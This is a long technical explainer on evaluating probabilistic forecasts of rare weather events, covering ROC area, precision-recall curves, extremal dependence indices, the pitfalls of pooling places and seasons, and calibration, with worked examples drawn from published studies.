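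Ben Bouallègue and Richardson compared ranking occasions by the ensemble mean alone with ranking them by the votes, for rain above the 99th percentile of the local climate. The mean had a larger trapezoidal AUC, but it gave no user more economic value and was no better anywhere on a graph of precision against hit rate. A developer who chose between the two by trapezoidal AUC would have picked the worse forecast. The mean's AUC was larger because the mean has few ties and so a complete curve, while the votes lose area to the long straight line.

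### Below a base rate of 3%

Ben Bouallègue and Richardson calculated the AUC separately for events above 20, 40 and 50 mm in four regions and four seasons. The base rates ranged from about 6% to well under 1%. The binormal AUC rose slightly as the event became rarer, and so did the trapezoidal AUC after they had ranked the occasions that had no votes. The trapezoidal AUC of the raw votes fell once the base rate was below about 3%.

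The 3% base rate is close to the 2% that the rule of thumb gives for 50 members. Smaller ensembles should show the drop at higher base rates, so 3% is not a general boundary. Differences in how predictable rain is between regions and seasons cannot explain why the three ROC areas diverge, because all three come from the same forecasts.

Rare events also leave less data. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson resampled the forecasts and found the range containing the middle 90% of the resulting areas. With all three methods, the range was wider for rarer events. It was widest for the binormal AUC, because points close together leave the slope of the fitted line uncertain. At base rates below 1%, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson considered the uncertainty too large to draw useful conclusions from either area computed from the raw votes. The area computed from ranked occasions was more stable.

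### Achieved and potential discrimination

The trapezoidal AUC measures discrimination with a particular set of forecast categories, and the binormal AUC estimates what the same system could achieve with enough categories. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson recommend calculating both. If the two areas are close, more categories would add little. If the trapezoidal AUC is clearly lower, the forecaster may be able to improve discrimination by ranking the occasions when no member predicts the event or by correcting the members.

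They also recommend using every vote count instead of fixed probability bins, and stating which quantity the forecaster ranked and how many steps it had. Two systems should have the same steps and predict the event with similar frequency if their underlying discrimination is to be compared. The trapezoidal AUC remains the right choice for testing the effect of the steps, because the binormal AUC is insensitive to them.

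A large ensemble can have a truncated curve if its provider publishes too few categories. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (Ben Bouallègue, 2023) compared ECMWF's extreme forecast index with a newer index based on the same 50 members. The extreme forecast index measures how unusual the ensemble is for the place and season. The event was daily rain above the 95th percentile of the local climate in Europe in the summer of 2021. With 500 thresholds each, the two indices had similar ROC curves. With only the few levels used on maps, the extreme forecast index lost much of the upper part of its curve, especially at longer lead times. Its lowest map level was 0.3, and six days ahead most of its values were below 0.5.

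On the mapped levels, the newer index's ROC area six days ahead was almost 40% closer to perfect than the older index's. The newer index separated extreme from ordinary days as well at seven days as the older one did at four. Nearly all of this advantage came from the choice of levels, so adding lower levels to the older index would probably have given it much of the same improvement. Someone who sees only the map still gets better discrimination from the newer index.

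How much the missing part of the curve matters depends on the user's cost-loss ratio. If one vote in 50 means about a 2% chance, a user with a ratio above 0.02, such as the road authority with its ratio of 0.125, would not act without a vote, so ranking the occasions with no votes would not change that user's decisions. Yet the region beyond the one-vote point gets most of the weight in the trapezoidal AUC because it covers most of the graph's width. That region matters only to users whose potential loss is more than 50 times the cost of protection, such as a dam operator who can cheaply lower the water level before a flood. A forecast of "no votes" is too coarse for them, and a binormal AUC of 0.93 does not help unless they also have a way to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

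## Can the area be high when most warnings are false?

It can, especially when the event is rare. Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on the base rate π, but the chance that a warning is right does. Hits make up a share π*H* of all occasions and false alarms a share (1 − π)*F*, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

For the five-member ensemble at a threshold of two votes, *H* is 0.90 and *F* is 0.1875. When the event happens on 20% of days, 55% of the warnings are right. If the event happened on only 1% of days, and the votes before events and before non-events followed the same pattern, then in 10,000 days the ensemble would catch 90 of the 100 events and raise about 1,856 false alarms. Under 5% of its warnings would be right, but the curve and its AUC of 0.910 would not change.

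| Vote threshold | *H* | *F* | Precision, base rate 20% | Precision, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.0125 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.0375 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.0875 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.1875 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

The odds that a warning is right are the base-rate odds times the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate, *H*/*F*. At a base rate of 1%, most warnings are right only if this ratio is more than 99. The ensemble's highest ratio is 24, when all five members agree. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives a milder example in which the AUC is 0.934 at base rates of 50% and 5%, but precision falls from 94.4% to 47.2%.

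Warnings with low precision can still be useful. At the 1% base rate, a dam operator with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 should still act at two votes, and would get 71% of the value of a perfect forecast even though 19 warnings in 20 are false. The road authority, with a ratio of 0.125, should wait for all five votes and would get only 12%, although the AUC is the same for both.

### Easy non-events

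So far the false alarm rate has stayed fixed while the base rate fell. But a record often has a low base rate because it includes many days when nobody would expect the event. Adding 920 quiet days to the example, with no votes and no event, gives a very different result from adding 920 non-event days like the 80 already there:

| | Original 100 days | 920 similar non-event days added | 920 quiet days added |
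|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| False alarms at two votes | 15 | about 188 | 15 |
| *F* at two votes | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.015 |
| Precision at two votes | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| AUC | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.970 |

Adding the quiet days does not change the number of hits or false alarms. The AUC rises because the 15 false alarms are now divided by 1,000 non-event days instead of 80. More quiet days would bring it close to 0.975 but no higher, because the one event day without votes can only tie with them. The new area is correct for the longer record, but the increase comes from days that needed little skill to forecast, just as including July can raise the AUC of heavy-snow forecasts.

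In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) made both kinds of change to real data, using a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. (This is Eve Richardson, who works in immunology, not the Richardson of the cost-loss model.) Adding randomly chosen non-binding parts left the AUC unchanged, while adding copies of the non-binding part with the lowest score raised it. Richardson and colleagues think the second effect explains why ecologists have found that the AUC of a species map increases when the map covers a larger region. They attribute the increase to an easier task, not to rarity itself. The distinction is fair, but a reader cannot make it from an AUC of 0.970 alone.

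The Warn-on-Forecast System is NOAA's experimental ensemble for forecasting thunderstorms over the next few hours. In *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards*, Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of machine-learning model on its 18-member forecasts from 81 spring days. The models predicted which forecast storm tracks would match a report of a tornado, severe hail or severe wind. Only 1.2% of the tracks matched a tornado report, 2.5% a severe hail report and 4% a severe wind report. All three models had average AUCs above 0.9 for every hazard, and a simple measure of rotation in the forecast storms had AUCs near or above 0.9.

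Flora and colleagues warned that these areas could be misleading. Many tracks were small, some predicted by a single member. These small tracks rarely matched a report, so the models could easily classify them as non-events. Flora and colleagues gave this as the reason the AUC was higher for the rarer hazards. But on a measure based on precision and hit rate, for forecasts starting within the first hour, all three models did worse on tornadoes, the rarest hazard, than on hail or wind.

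### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall. Meteorologists call the same graph a performance diagram. Neither axis uses correct rejections, so days when no ensemble member predicts the event and it doesn't occur affect only the last point, where the forecaster warns every day.

For the five-member ensemble, the curve falls from a precision of 0.86 at a hit rate of 0.30 to 0.20 at a hit rate of 1. It always ends at the base rate, because someone who warns every day is right as often as the event happens. Random warnings have the same average precision at any hit rate, so the no-skill line is horizontal at the base rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives its height as 0.5 for equal numbers of events and non-events and 0.09 for one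 event per ten non-events. Flora and colleagues use a lower line, π*H*/(1 − π + π*H*), and also call it no skill. That line assumes a false alarm rate of 1 at every hit rate, so it describes the worst possible ranking rather than random warnings.

The usual summary of the curve is average precision, which weights the precision at each threshold by the hit rate gained there:

$$\text{average precision} = \sum_{v=0}^{M} (H_v - H_{v+1}) \times \text{precision}_v$$

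In the example it is 0.70. Adding the 920 quiet days lowers it only to 0.69, while adding the 920 similar days lowers it to 0.20. The AUC, in contrast, changes more when the quiet days are added than when the similar days are.

The two graphs still agree whenever one forecast is better throughout. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that one forecast's curve dominates another's (is never lower and is somewhere higher) in one graph exactly when it does in the other. This follows from the precision formula because all forecasts for the same record share one base rate. At any given hit rate, the forecast with fewer false alarms therefore has both the lower *F* and the higher precision. Pic and colleagues restate the result for weather forecasts, using curves with the dents repaired.

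Only when the curves cross can the two areas rank forecasts differently. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated a pair of forecasts that Richardson and colleagues later used in their reply. From the score distributions, the first has the curve $H = F^{1/4}$ and the second $H = 1-(1-F)^4$. Both have an AUC of exactly 0.8. With a base rate of 1%, they compare as follows:

| *F* | *H*, first forecast | Precision | *H*, second forecast | Precision |
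|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The area under the precision-recall curve is much higher for the first forecast (about 0.26) than for the second (about 0.03), but the first is better only for users whose cost-loss ratio is above the base rate, because they rarely warn. Users with a ratio below the base rate warn often and do better with the second.

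### The dispute over rare events

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots can mislead when events are rare because readers take a low false alarm rate to mean that few warnings are false. In one of their examples, the hit rate is 0.6 and the false alarm rate is 0.4. Precision is 0.6 with 10 events and 10 non-events, but falls to 0.33 with 5 events and 15 non-events. They recommend precision-recall plots as an accurate guide to future performance, but the plots are accurate only if the event remains as common as it was in the test. If the base rate changes, the formula gives the new precision directly from the ROC points, whereas a precision-recall curve must first be converted back to ROC points.

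Richardson and colleagues defend the ROC area because it does not depend on the base rate. They simulated three forecasts of different quality at base rates of 1%, 10% and 50%, with 10,000 cases and 1,000 repetitions each. The typical ROC area of each forecast stayed the same, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. This independence helps a forecast centre compare its forecasts from a stormy year with those from a calm one, because forecasters do not control the number of storms.

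There is also no simple way to remove the effect of the base rate from average precision. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) divides average precision by the base rate to show the gain over guessing. In the five-member example, that ratio is 3.5 at a base rate of 20% and 11.5 at 1%, although the hit and false alarm rates are identical. The ratios differ partly because the maximum is 5 at a base rate of 20% and 100 at 1%. Richardson and colleagues tried dividing by the base rate, subtracting it, and rescaling the area between the base rate and 1, but none of these worked. *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, by Flach and Kull, instead transforms both axes before measuring the area, but few researchers have adopted this method.

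*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines which errors each area penalizes. Suppose 20 events and 80 non-events all have different scores, and a developer corrects one neighbouring pair in which the non-event ranks above the event. The AUC rises by 1/1,600, or about 0.0006, wherever the pair is. Average precision rises by 0.025 if the pair is at the very top, but by only 0.0004 if it is in places 49 and 50 and the event is the last of the 20. Average precision therefore gives more weight to improvements among the highest scores, however common the event is.

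Choosing by precision-recall area can put groups with a low base rate at a disadvantage. In one simulation, McDermott and colleagues mixed two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%, then repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Choosing by precision-recall area improved the ranking within the 5% group but worsened it within the 1% group, while choosing by ROC area improved both. The effect was weaker on real data, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates.

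McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve the better measure for rare events. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most frequently cited paper was by Davis and Goadrich, who argued that precision-recall curves may be more informative for rare events but did not claim that the area under them is a better measure.

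McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area for comparisons where the costs of errors are unknown, because it credits every correction equally. But equal credit is not neutral, since any single number assumes a particular kind of user. Pic and colleagues make this point and add that only dominance gives an objective ranking. At a base rate of 1%, false alarm rates above 0.1 take up 90% of the ROC graph's width, and in that region at least nine warnings in ten are false. Many users would never accept so many false warnings, so corrections there would not help them.

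A partial AUC, which measures the area only up to a chosen false alarm rate, is a compromise. Richardson and colleagues use a limit of 0.1 and rescale the result so that guessing still scores 0.5. The two crossing forecasts, both with a full AUC of 0.8, then score 0.71 and 0.57. But the limit has to suit the task. Richardson and colleagues suggest 0.1 for a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, yet at that rate nearly 10,000 useless antibodies could pass. A limit near 0.001 would suit that researcher better. Adding easy non-events to a record also raises the partial area.

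The disagreement continues. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that the ROC area can mislead when events are rare. In *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) reject it because they want to limit the false alarm ratio in work such as fraud detection. Their alternative averages the best hit rate achievable at each permitted false alarm ratio. Over all ratios, this average is the area under the precision-recall curve with the axes exchanged, but they also restrict it to low ratios, which suits their purpose better. For most forecasts of rare events, the ROC curve should come with the base rate and the precision at the thresholds people would use.

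### Extremal dependence indices

For forecasts that give only a yes or a no, *H* − *F* and several other common scores shrink towards zero for almost any real system as the event threshold rises and the event becomes rarer. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) warned in *The extreme dependency score* that this gives the false impression that nobody can forecast rare events with skill. The score they proposed measured how fast the hit rate falls as the event becomes rarer, but it did not account for false alarms, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by always predicting the event.

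Christopher Ferro and David Stephenson corrected this in *Extremal Dependence Indices*. Their extremal dependence index, EDI, uses only the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H}{\ln F + \ln H}$$

The extremal dependence index (EDI) is 0 when the hit rate *H* equals the false alarm rate *F*, as with random warnings, and approaches 1 for a perfect forecast. For the rain forecasts at Eskdalemuir, the EDI settles near two thirds at high rain thresholds, even though both rates keep falling. An EDI of two thirds means that $H = F^{0.2}$. If the forecaster issues as many warnings as there are events, *F* is close to the base rate when events are rare, so each time the event becomes ten times rarer, the hit rate falls by about 37%, compared with 90% for random warnings.

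Ferro and Stephenson recommend matching the number of warnings to the number of events before calculating the index. In the five-member example, a threshold of three votes comes closest, with 22 warnings for 20 events, and gives an EDI of 0.79. Without this rule, the same ensemble's EDI could range from 0.57 at five votes to 0.90 at one vote.

All points with the same EDI lie on a curve of the form $H = F^{\delta}$, which has an area of 1/(1 + δ). If an ensemble's ROC curve has this shape, its EDI equals its ROC skill score, 2 × AUC − 1. In the example, the two scores are fairly close, at 0.79 and 0.82. Scoring the three-vote decision alone by *H* − *F* gives only 0.66. If the assumed shape holds, one well-chosen point can therefore indicate the skill of a whole system, which helps when a forecast has no other thresholds or when much of its curve is missing.

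A symmetric version, SEDI, stays the same if events and non-events exchange labels:

$$\text{SEDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H - \ln(1-F) + \ln(1-H)}{\ln F + \ln H + \ln(1-F) + \ln(1-H)}$$

Pic and colleagues report that the developers of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, used the highest SEDI to choose a point on a precision-recall curve. That point can have different numbers of warnings and events. In the five-member example, it is at two votes, with 33 warnings for 20 events.

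Neither index gives the precision of the warnings. In an example from Ferro and Stephenson with a hit rate of 0.55 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, the EDI is 0.67 at base rates of both 10% and 30%, but precision rises from 0.55 to 0.83. Easy non-events also raise the index. Adding the 920 quiet days raises the five-member ensemble's EDI at three votes from 0.79 to 0.89. At a base rate of 0.1%, if a system with an EDI of two thirds issued as many warnings as there are events, about three in four of its warnings would be false.

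## What goes wrong when places and seasons are pooled?

Combining places or seasons with different base rates can raise the AUC, much as adding quiet days does. It can produce a high AUC from forecasts that have no skill anywhere. Hamill and Juras studied the problem partly because Hamill had earlier published a ROC curve that made five-day forecasts of wind speed look much better than experience suggested.

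### Two islands without skill

Hamill and Juras imagine a planet with a global ocean and two small islands. The daily maximum temperature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 on both islands, with mean +*a* on the warm island and −*a* on the cold one. The event is a maximum above zero. Nobody can predict anything about tomorrow beyond these distributions. Each island's forecast is a 100-member ensemble drawn at random from its own climate, so on each island the votes are unrelated to the temperature that follows.

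The AUC is 0.5 on either island alone. But when Hamill and Juras pooled 40,000 days from each island, the ROC skill score rose steadily with *a*.

Counting pairs gives the size of the effect. On the warm island the event has probability *p* = Φ(*a*), and on the cold island 1 − *p*. With *a* = 1, *p* is 0.84, so the warm island's ensemble has about 84 votes every day and the cold island's about 16. These counts have a standard deviation of less than 4, so they practically never overlap. In 100 days on each island, the warm one has about 84 event days and 16 non-event days, and the cold one has the reverse:

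| Event day | Non-event day | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm island | Cold island | 84 × 84 = 7,056 | 7,056 |
| Warm island | Warm island | 84 × 16 = 1,344 | 672 |
| Cold island | Cold island | 16 × 84 = 1,344 | 672 |
| Cold island | Warm island | 16 × 16 = 256 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 8,400 |

Pairs from the same island score one half on average because the votes are random. The total is 0.84 of the maximum. For any *a* large enough to keep the vote counts apart,

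$$\text{AUC} = p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = p = \Phi(a)$$

and the ROC skill score is 2Φ(*a*) − 1. With *a* = 1 it is 0.68, and with *a* = 2 it is 0.95. Ensemble size hardly matters, since five members instead of 100 would still give an AUC of 0.84 when *a* = 1. So would a forecaster who said "84%" on the warm island and "16%" on the cold one every day of the year. All the apparent skill comes from knowing which island is warmer.

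Pooling seasons can inflate the AUC just as pooling islands can. If an event happens on 60% of summer days and 10% of winter days, someone who warns every day in summer and never in winter has a hit rate of 0.86 and a false alarm rate of 0.31. That gives an AUC of 0.77 without using a weather forecast. Hamill and Juras caution that pooling different times of day can cause the same problem.

Pooling also makes good forecasts harder to tell from mediocre ones. At *a* = 2, only about 4 pairs in 100 compare two days on the same island. Most of the others compare an event on the warm island with a non-event on the cold one, and a mediocre forecast gets nearly all of those right too.

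### Knowing where and knowing when

One could argue that the pooled score is correct if the reference is a climate that mixes both islands. In slides on their work, Hamill and Juras answer that one can calculate the score this way but shouldn't, because the island is a hidden variable that leads people to wrong conclusions. They are right when it comes to judging the day's forecast, since the islanders already know their own climate. But for an aid agency with one team to send to either island, it is useful to know which island is at greater risk.

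Research on armed conflict has examples of both uses. Mueller and Rauh (2018), in *Reading Between the Lines*, forecast outbreaks of civil war one year ahead for 1996 to 2014. One of their models used only each country's average rate of past outbreaks, and its pooled AUC was 0.81. They then removed every country's constant baseline risk from the forecasts and scored what remained:

| Model | AUC with baseline risk | AUC without it |
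|---|---|---|
| Past outbreaks only | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Rainfall in Africa | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Economic and political data | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Newspaper topics | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The last model, their own, tracks the topics of about 700,000 newspaper articles. It looked hardly better than the rainfall model before the adjustment, but far better after it. The comparison is rough because the models cover different countries and years. The adjusted scores still pool all countries under one threshold, so they are not averages of national AUCs.

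*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Blattman, Dube and colleagues, 2019) predicted which Indonesian subdistricts would have at least five violent incidents in the following year, with an AUC of 0.935. Using only characteristics that stayed fixed in the data, such as terrain and religious mix, gave an AUC of 0.920. The models did poorly at predicting how far a place would depart from its own average, and Blattman and colleagues concluded that the models fell short of a workable early-warning system.

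They still considered it valuable for a government with few resources to know where violence was likely. Predicting this well took more than the previous year's outcome, which alone gave an AUC of only 0.81. An AUC of 0.935 is thus good evidence for deciding where to station police, but little evidence for deciding which year to reinforce them.

### Places with more events count for more

Hamill and Juras changed the islands to show another effect of pooling. Both islands now have a mean temperature of zero, and the event is a temperature above 2. On the first island, the standard deviation is 1 and the forecasts have no skill. On the second, forecasts and observations have a correlation of 0.9, and the standard deviation increases from 1 to 3.

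As it grows, events on the second island rise from 3% to 26% of days, and that island's share of all events reaches 92%, so it almost entirely determines the pooled hit rate. The pooled ROC skill score rises, although the correlation stays the same and the second island's own ROC skill score falls slightly. Pooling would understate skill if the island with good forecasts had few events, but in Hamill and Juras's experience overstatement is more common.

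Pooling can make a large difference to the scores of real rain forecasts, at least to the equitable threat score, which measures hits after a correction for chance. Hamill and Juras calculated this score for 25 winters of US forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain. It was about 0.42 when they put every grid point in one table, and 0.28 when they sorted the grid into six groups of points with similar base rates, scored each group and averaged the results.

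### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to define the event separately for each place, since a temperature that is extreme in Helsinki may be ordinary in Madrid. If the event on each island is a temperature above that island's own median, both base rates are 0.5 and the pooled AUC falls back to 0.5. Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023), in *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, used local percentiles to compare ECMWF's forecasts with those of Pangu-Weather, Huawei's machine-learning model. They also took separate percentiles for forecasts and observations. A model that is always two degrees too warm therefore does not score worse, so users need to check for such a bias separately. If the record covers several seasons, the percentiles must vary with the season too.

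Using local percentiles, however, changes the event being scored. A gardener worried about frost needs a forecast for the same temperature everywhere. Pic and colleagues give an example from Switzerland, where the national weather service bases its heat warnings on fixed daily mean temperatures of 25 °C and 27 °C. The base rates therefore differ between places, and a score for the coolest or warmest tenth of local days would not test those warnings.

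When the event has to stay fixed, Hamill and Juras recommend a separate curve for each group of places or dates with a similar base rate. If readers want one number, they suggest a weighted average of the groups' areas,

$$\overline{\text{AUC}} = \sum_k \frac{m_k}{m}\,\text{AUC}_k$$

where $m_k$ is the number of occasions in group *k* and *m* is the total. For the original two islands, the average is 0.5.

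Splitting the record leaves fewer events in each group, and a station with no events has no AUC. Local AUCs based on few events are noisy. At a station with two event days, each event day is in half of the pairs, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the local AUC by 0.5. The weights $m_k/m$ make the noise worse because a station with two events counts as much as one with 30. Weighting by the number of pairs would reduce the noise, but would again give more influence to places with many events.

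Small samples can also make local percentiles inaccurate, so Hamill and Juras advise estimating the local climate from a long independent record rather than from the few years under test. Grouping points more broadly is a reasonable compromise. In the US rain example, dividing the points into more than six groups hardly changed the result.

### How adding tables can reverse a ranking

Forecast centres often want to compare several systems over thousands of places, using one curve for each system. The usual method is to add up the tables from all the places. In September 2026, Pic and colleagues examined whether this keeps the systems in the right order.

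One test of pooling is whether it preserves dominance between forecasts, judged on ROC curves that have been made concave. When forecast A dominates forecast B, every user can do at least as well with A, whatever their cost-loss ratio. If A dominates B at every place, the pooled curves should not suggest that some users would be better off with B.

Adding the tables of yes-or-no forecasts preserves dominance. If A dominates B at each place, it has at least as many hits and no more false alarms there, so the same is true of the totals. The ranking by precision, the share of warnings that are right, can reverse because the two forecasts may issue different numbers of warnings at each place. In an example from Pic and colleagues, A is right in 4 of 5 warnings at one place and 2 of 8 at another, while B is right in 6 of 8 and 1 of 5. A has the higher precision at both places, but in total B is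 right in 7 of 13 warnings and A in 6 of 13. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Combining places into one ROC curve is difficult when the forecasts have many possible thresholds, because each point on the curve needs a threshold from every place and someone has to decide which ones belong together. Suppose an ensemble predicts heavy rain too often in the mountains and too rarely on the coast. A threshold of 10 votes then produces frequent warnings in the mountains and few on the coast, so the combined table mixes two very different rates of warning.

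Pic and colleagues demonstrate the problem using two places where the observations follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The event is an observation above 1.645, which puts it in the top 5%. Forecast A has a correlation of 0.85 with the observations and forecast B has 0.80, so A dominates B at both places. One of the forecasts varies twice as much at the second place as at the first, which does not affect its ROC curve at either place.

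Suppose A has the doubled scale, and a warning goes out at either place when the forecast exceeds 1.645. A then warns on 5% of days at the first place, where its ROC point is (0.023, 0.56), and on 21% of days at the second, where its point is (0.167, 0.94). Because the base rates are equal, adding the two tables gives the point halfway between these, (0.095, 0.75). This point lies below A's curve because the curve is concave.

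| At a false alarm rate of 0.095 | Hit rate of A | Hit rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Each place separately | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Tables added together | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Further right, at a false alarm rate of 0.35, A is ahead again with 0.99 against 0.98, so the combined curves cross. (The paper's text gives the doubled scale to B instead. With equal base rates, that version can't produce the crossing it reports, because the halfway points would only lower the curve that is already lower.)

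Pic and colleagues tested whether this happens with real forecasts by comparing three models' temperature forecasts for 2020 at two grid points, one near Shetland and one in East Greenland. The models were ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution run (HRES), GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Two days ahead, HRES dominated GraphCast at both points, and GraphCast dominated Pangu-Weather.

They first combined the two points using two existing rules for pairing thresholds. GraphCast's developers set each place's warning level at the same multiple of the distance from the local median to the event threshold. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues moved every warning level away from the event threshold by the same number of standard deviations of the local forecasts. Under both rules, the combined curves of HRES and GraphCast crossed, even though HRES was better at both points.

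### A method that keeps the order

Pic and colleagues propose pairing points by their position on the local ROC curves instead of by the forecast values. One version of their method works as follows:

1. At each place, repair each forecast's curve with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.
2. Pick a number *u* between 0 and 1 and draw the line *H* + *F* = 2*u* on every local graph.
3. Find the point where the forecast's curve meets the line. If it falls between two thresholds, interpolate between their tables.
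4. Add the tables from all the places and compute one hit rate and one false alarm rate.
5. Repeat for every *u* from 0 to 1.

The line slopes downwards, so a higher curve meets it further up and further left. The dominant forecast therefore adds at least as many hits and no more false alarms to the sum at every place, just as in the yes-or-no case. The combined curve also stays concave. With the new method, HRES stayed above GraphCast at the two grid points, and GraphCast stayed above Pangu-Weather.

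The interpolation is necessary because pairing the original tables can't always keep both the ranking and the concave shape. Pic and colleagues construct an example with two forecasts for places with base rates of 0.9 and 0.1, where no pairing keeps both.

The method also solves the two-island problem. In a long record, each island's curve is the diagonal, so *H* and *F* equal *u* on both islands. The combined curve is therefore also the diagonal, with an area of 0.5.

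Another version uses lines of equal frequency bias, which is the number of warnings divided by the number of events. When the bias is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this amounts to warning on the same share of days everywhere. It would be strange to warn as often in a desert as in a rainforest. *Spatial aggregation of ROC and PR curves*, a poster on the method by Pic, Zhang and colleagues, cites this version as an example of why keeping the ranking and the concave shape does not guarantee useful information.

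The method guarantees the order only if one forecast dominates at every place, which is rare on a global map. Pic and colleagues combined precision-recall curves for extreme summer heat over land, defined by the local 98th percentile, and found that none of the three models dominated everywhere. Pangu-Weather generally came last under both the old and new rules. Only under the old rules did its curves fall so low that they crossed the other models' curves for longer lead times. In this case, a higher combined curve does not mean that a user in a particular town should prefer that model.

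Adding tables also assumes that an event matters equally wherever it happens. Pic and colleagues suggest that weights, such as the area of each grid cell, could relax this assumption. Their method does not account for near misses. If a model forecasts a storm one grid cell away from where it occurs, the table still records a miss and a false alarm.

The local repairs are a more serious weakness when events are few. In the heat test, each land point had about 180 forecasts for each lead time, and in an unchanged climate a 98th-percentile event would occur in about four of them. With so few events, the repair raises the curve a lot. At a place with a single event, it raises the average AUC of random forecasts from 0.5 to 0.75. Combining thousands of such places would not remove this bias, because it has the same direction at each of them. A useful check is therefore to run the method on random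 draws from each place's own climate and see whether the combined AUC is near 0.5.

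## Does a larger area mean a better forecasting system?

If one system has an AUC of 0.91 and another has 0.88, the first ranked event days above non-event days more often in the record tested, but it is not necessarily the better system. Its probabilities may be wrong, some users may do better with the other system, the difference may be due to chance, or the test may have favoured one system.

### Probabilities ten times too small

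The AUC does not measure calibration, so a system can have a large AUC even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose the provider of the five-member ensemble divides every vote share by ten before publishing it, so that a unanimous vote becomes a 10% chance. The AUC stays the same because the forecasts keep their order, but the Brier score gets worse. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 otherwise), so lower scores are better.

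| Stated probability | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.910 | 0.092 |
| A tenth of the vote share | 0.910 | 0.174 |
| 20% every day | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| Observed event frequency for that vote count | 0.910 | 0.084 |

The constant forecast gives the same probability every day, yet it has a better Brier score than the shrunken vote shares. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, who acts when the stated probability exceeds 20%, would never act if they relied on the shrunken forecast, and would spend 100 instead of 43 over the 100 days.

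Defenders of the AUC usually argue that recalibration can correct such errors. Replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency, as in the last row, gives the same Brier score whether the original forecasts were the vote shares or a tenth of them. Assigning new probabilities to the vote counts cannot correct a poor ranking in this way, so on this view the AUC measures the part of forecast quality that is hardest to fix.

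The defence works only if there are enough past cases to fit the correction and future cases resemble them. The 0.084 in the table is too optimistic because the correction was fitted and scored on the same 100 days. Record-breaking weather is a harder test. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, applied a standard correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, to ECMWF's ensemble temperature forecasts for 2022. Three days ahead, record heat occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw ensemble predicted but only 0.72 times as often as the corrected ensemble predicted, so the correction overshot. It was also fitted separately at each grid point, which can change how days from different places rank against each other and therefore change the pooled AUC.

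### Three graphs instead of one number

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend looking at three graphs together:

- The reliability diagram, with the forecasts grouped by the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, shows calibration.
- The ROC curve, with its dents repaired by the same algorithm, shows discrimination.
- The Murphy diagram shows the combined effect of both on users with different cost-loss ratios.

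For the Murphy diagram, imagine a user with cost-loss ratio α who acts whenever the stated probability exceeds α. Over *n* occasions, and leaving aside probabilities exactly equal to α, the height of the curve is

$$S_\alpha = 2\alpha\,\frac{\text{false alarms}}{n} + 2(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\text{misses}}{n}$$

In the cost-loss model, this height is twice the user's average extra expense compared with perfect foresight, in units of the loss *L*. At α = 0.25, the vote shares lead to 15 false alarms and 2 misses, so the height is 0.105. The shrunken shares lead to 20 misses and a height of 0.30. At α = 0.5, the height is the fraction of yes-or-no forecasts that are wrong. The area under the whole curve is the Brier score. If one forecast has the lower curve at every α, no user would do better with the other.

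The Brier score also splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty, 0.160 in the example, is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score, and miscalibration is how much recalibration would improve the forecasts' own score. The original and shrunken vote shares have the same discrimination, 0.076, but miscalibration is 0.008 for the original shares and 0.090 for the shrunken ones.

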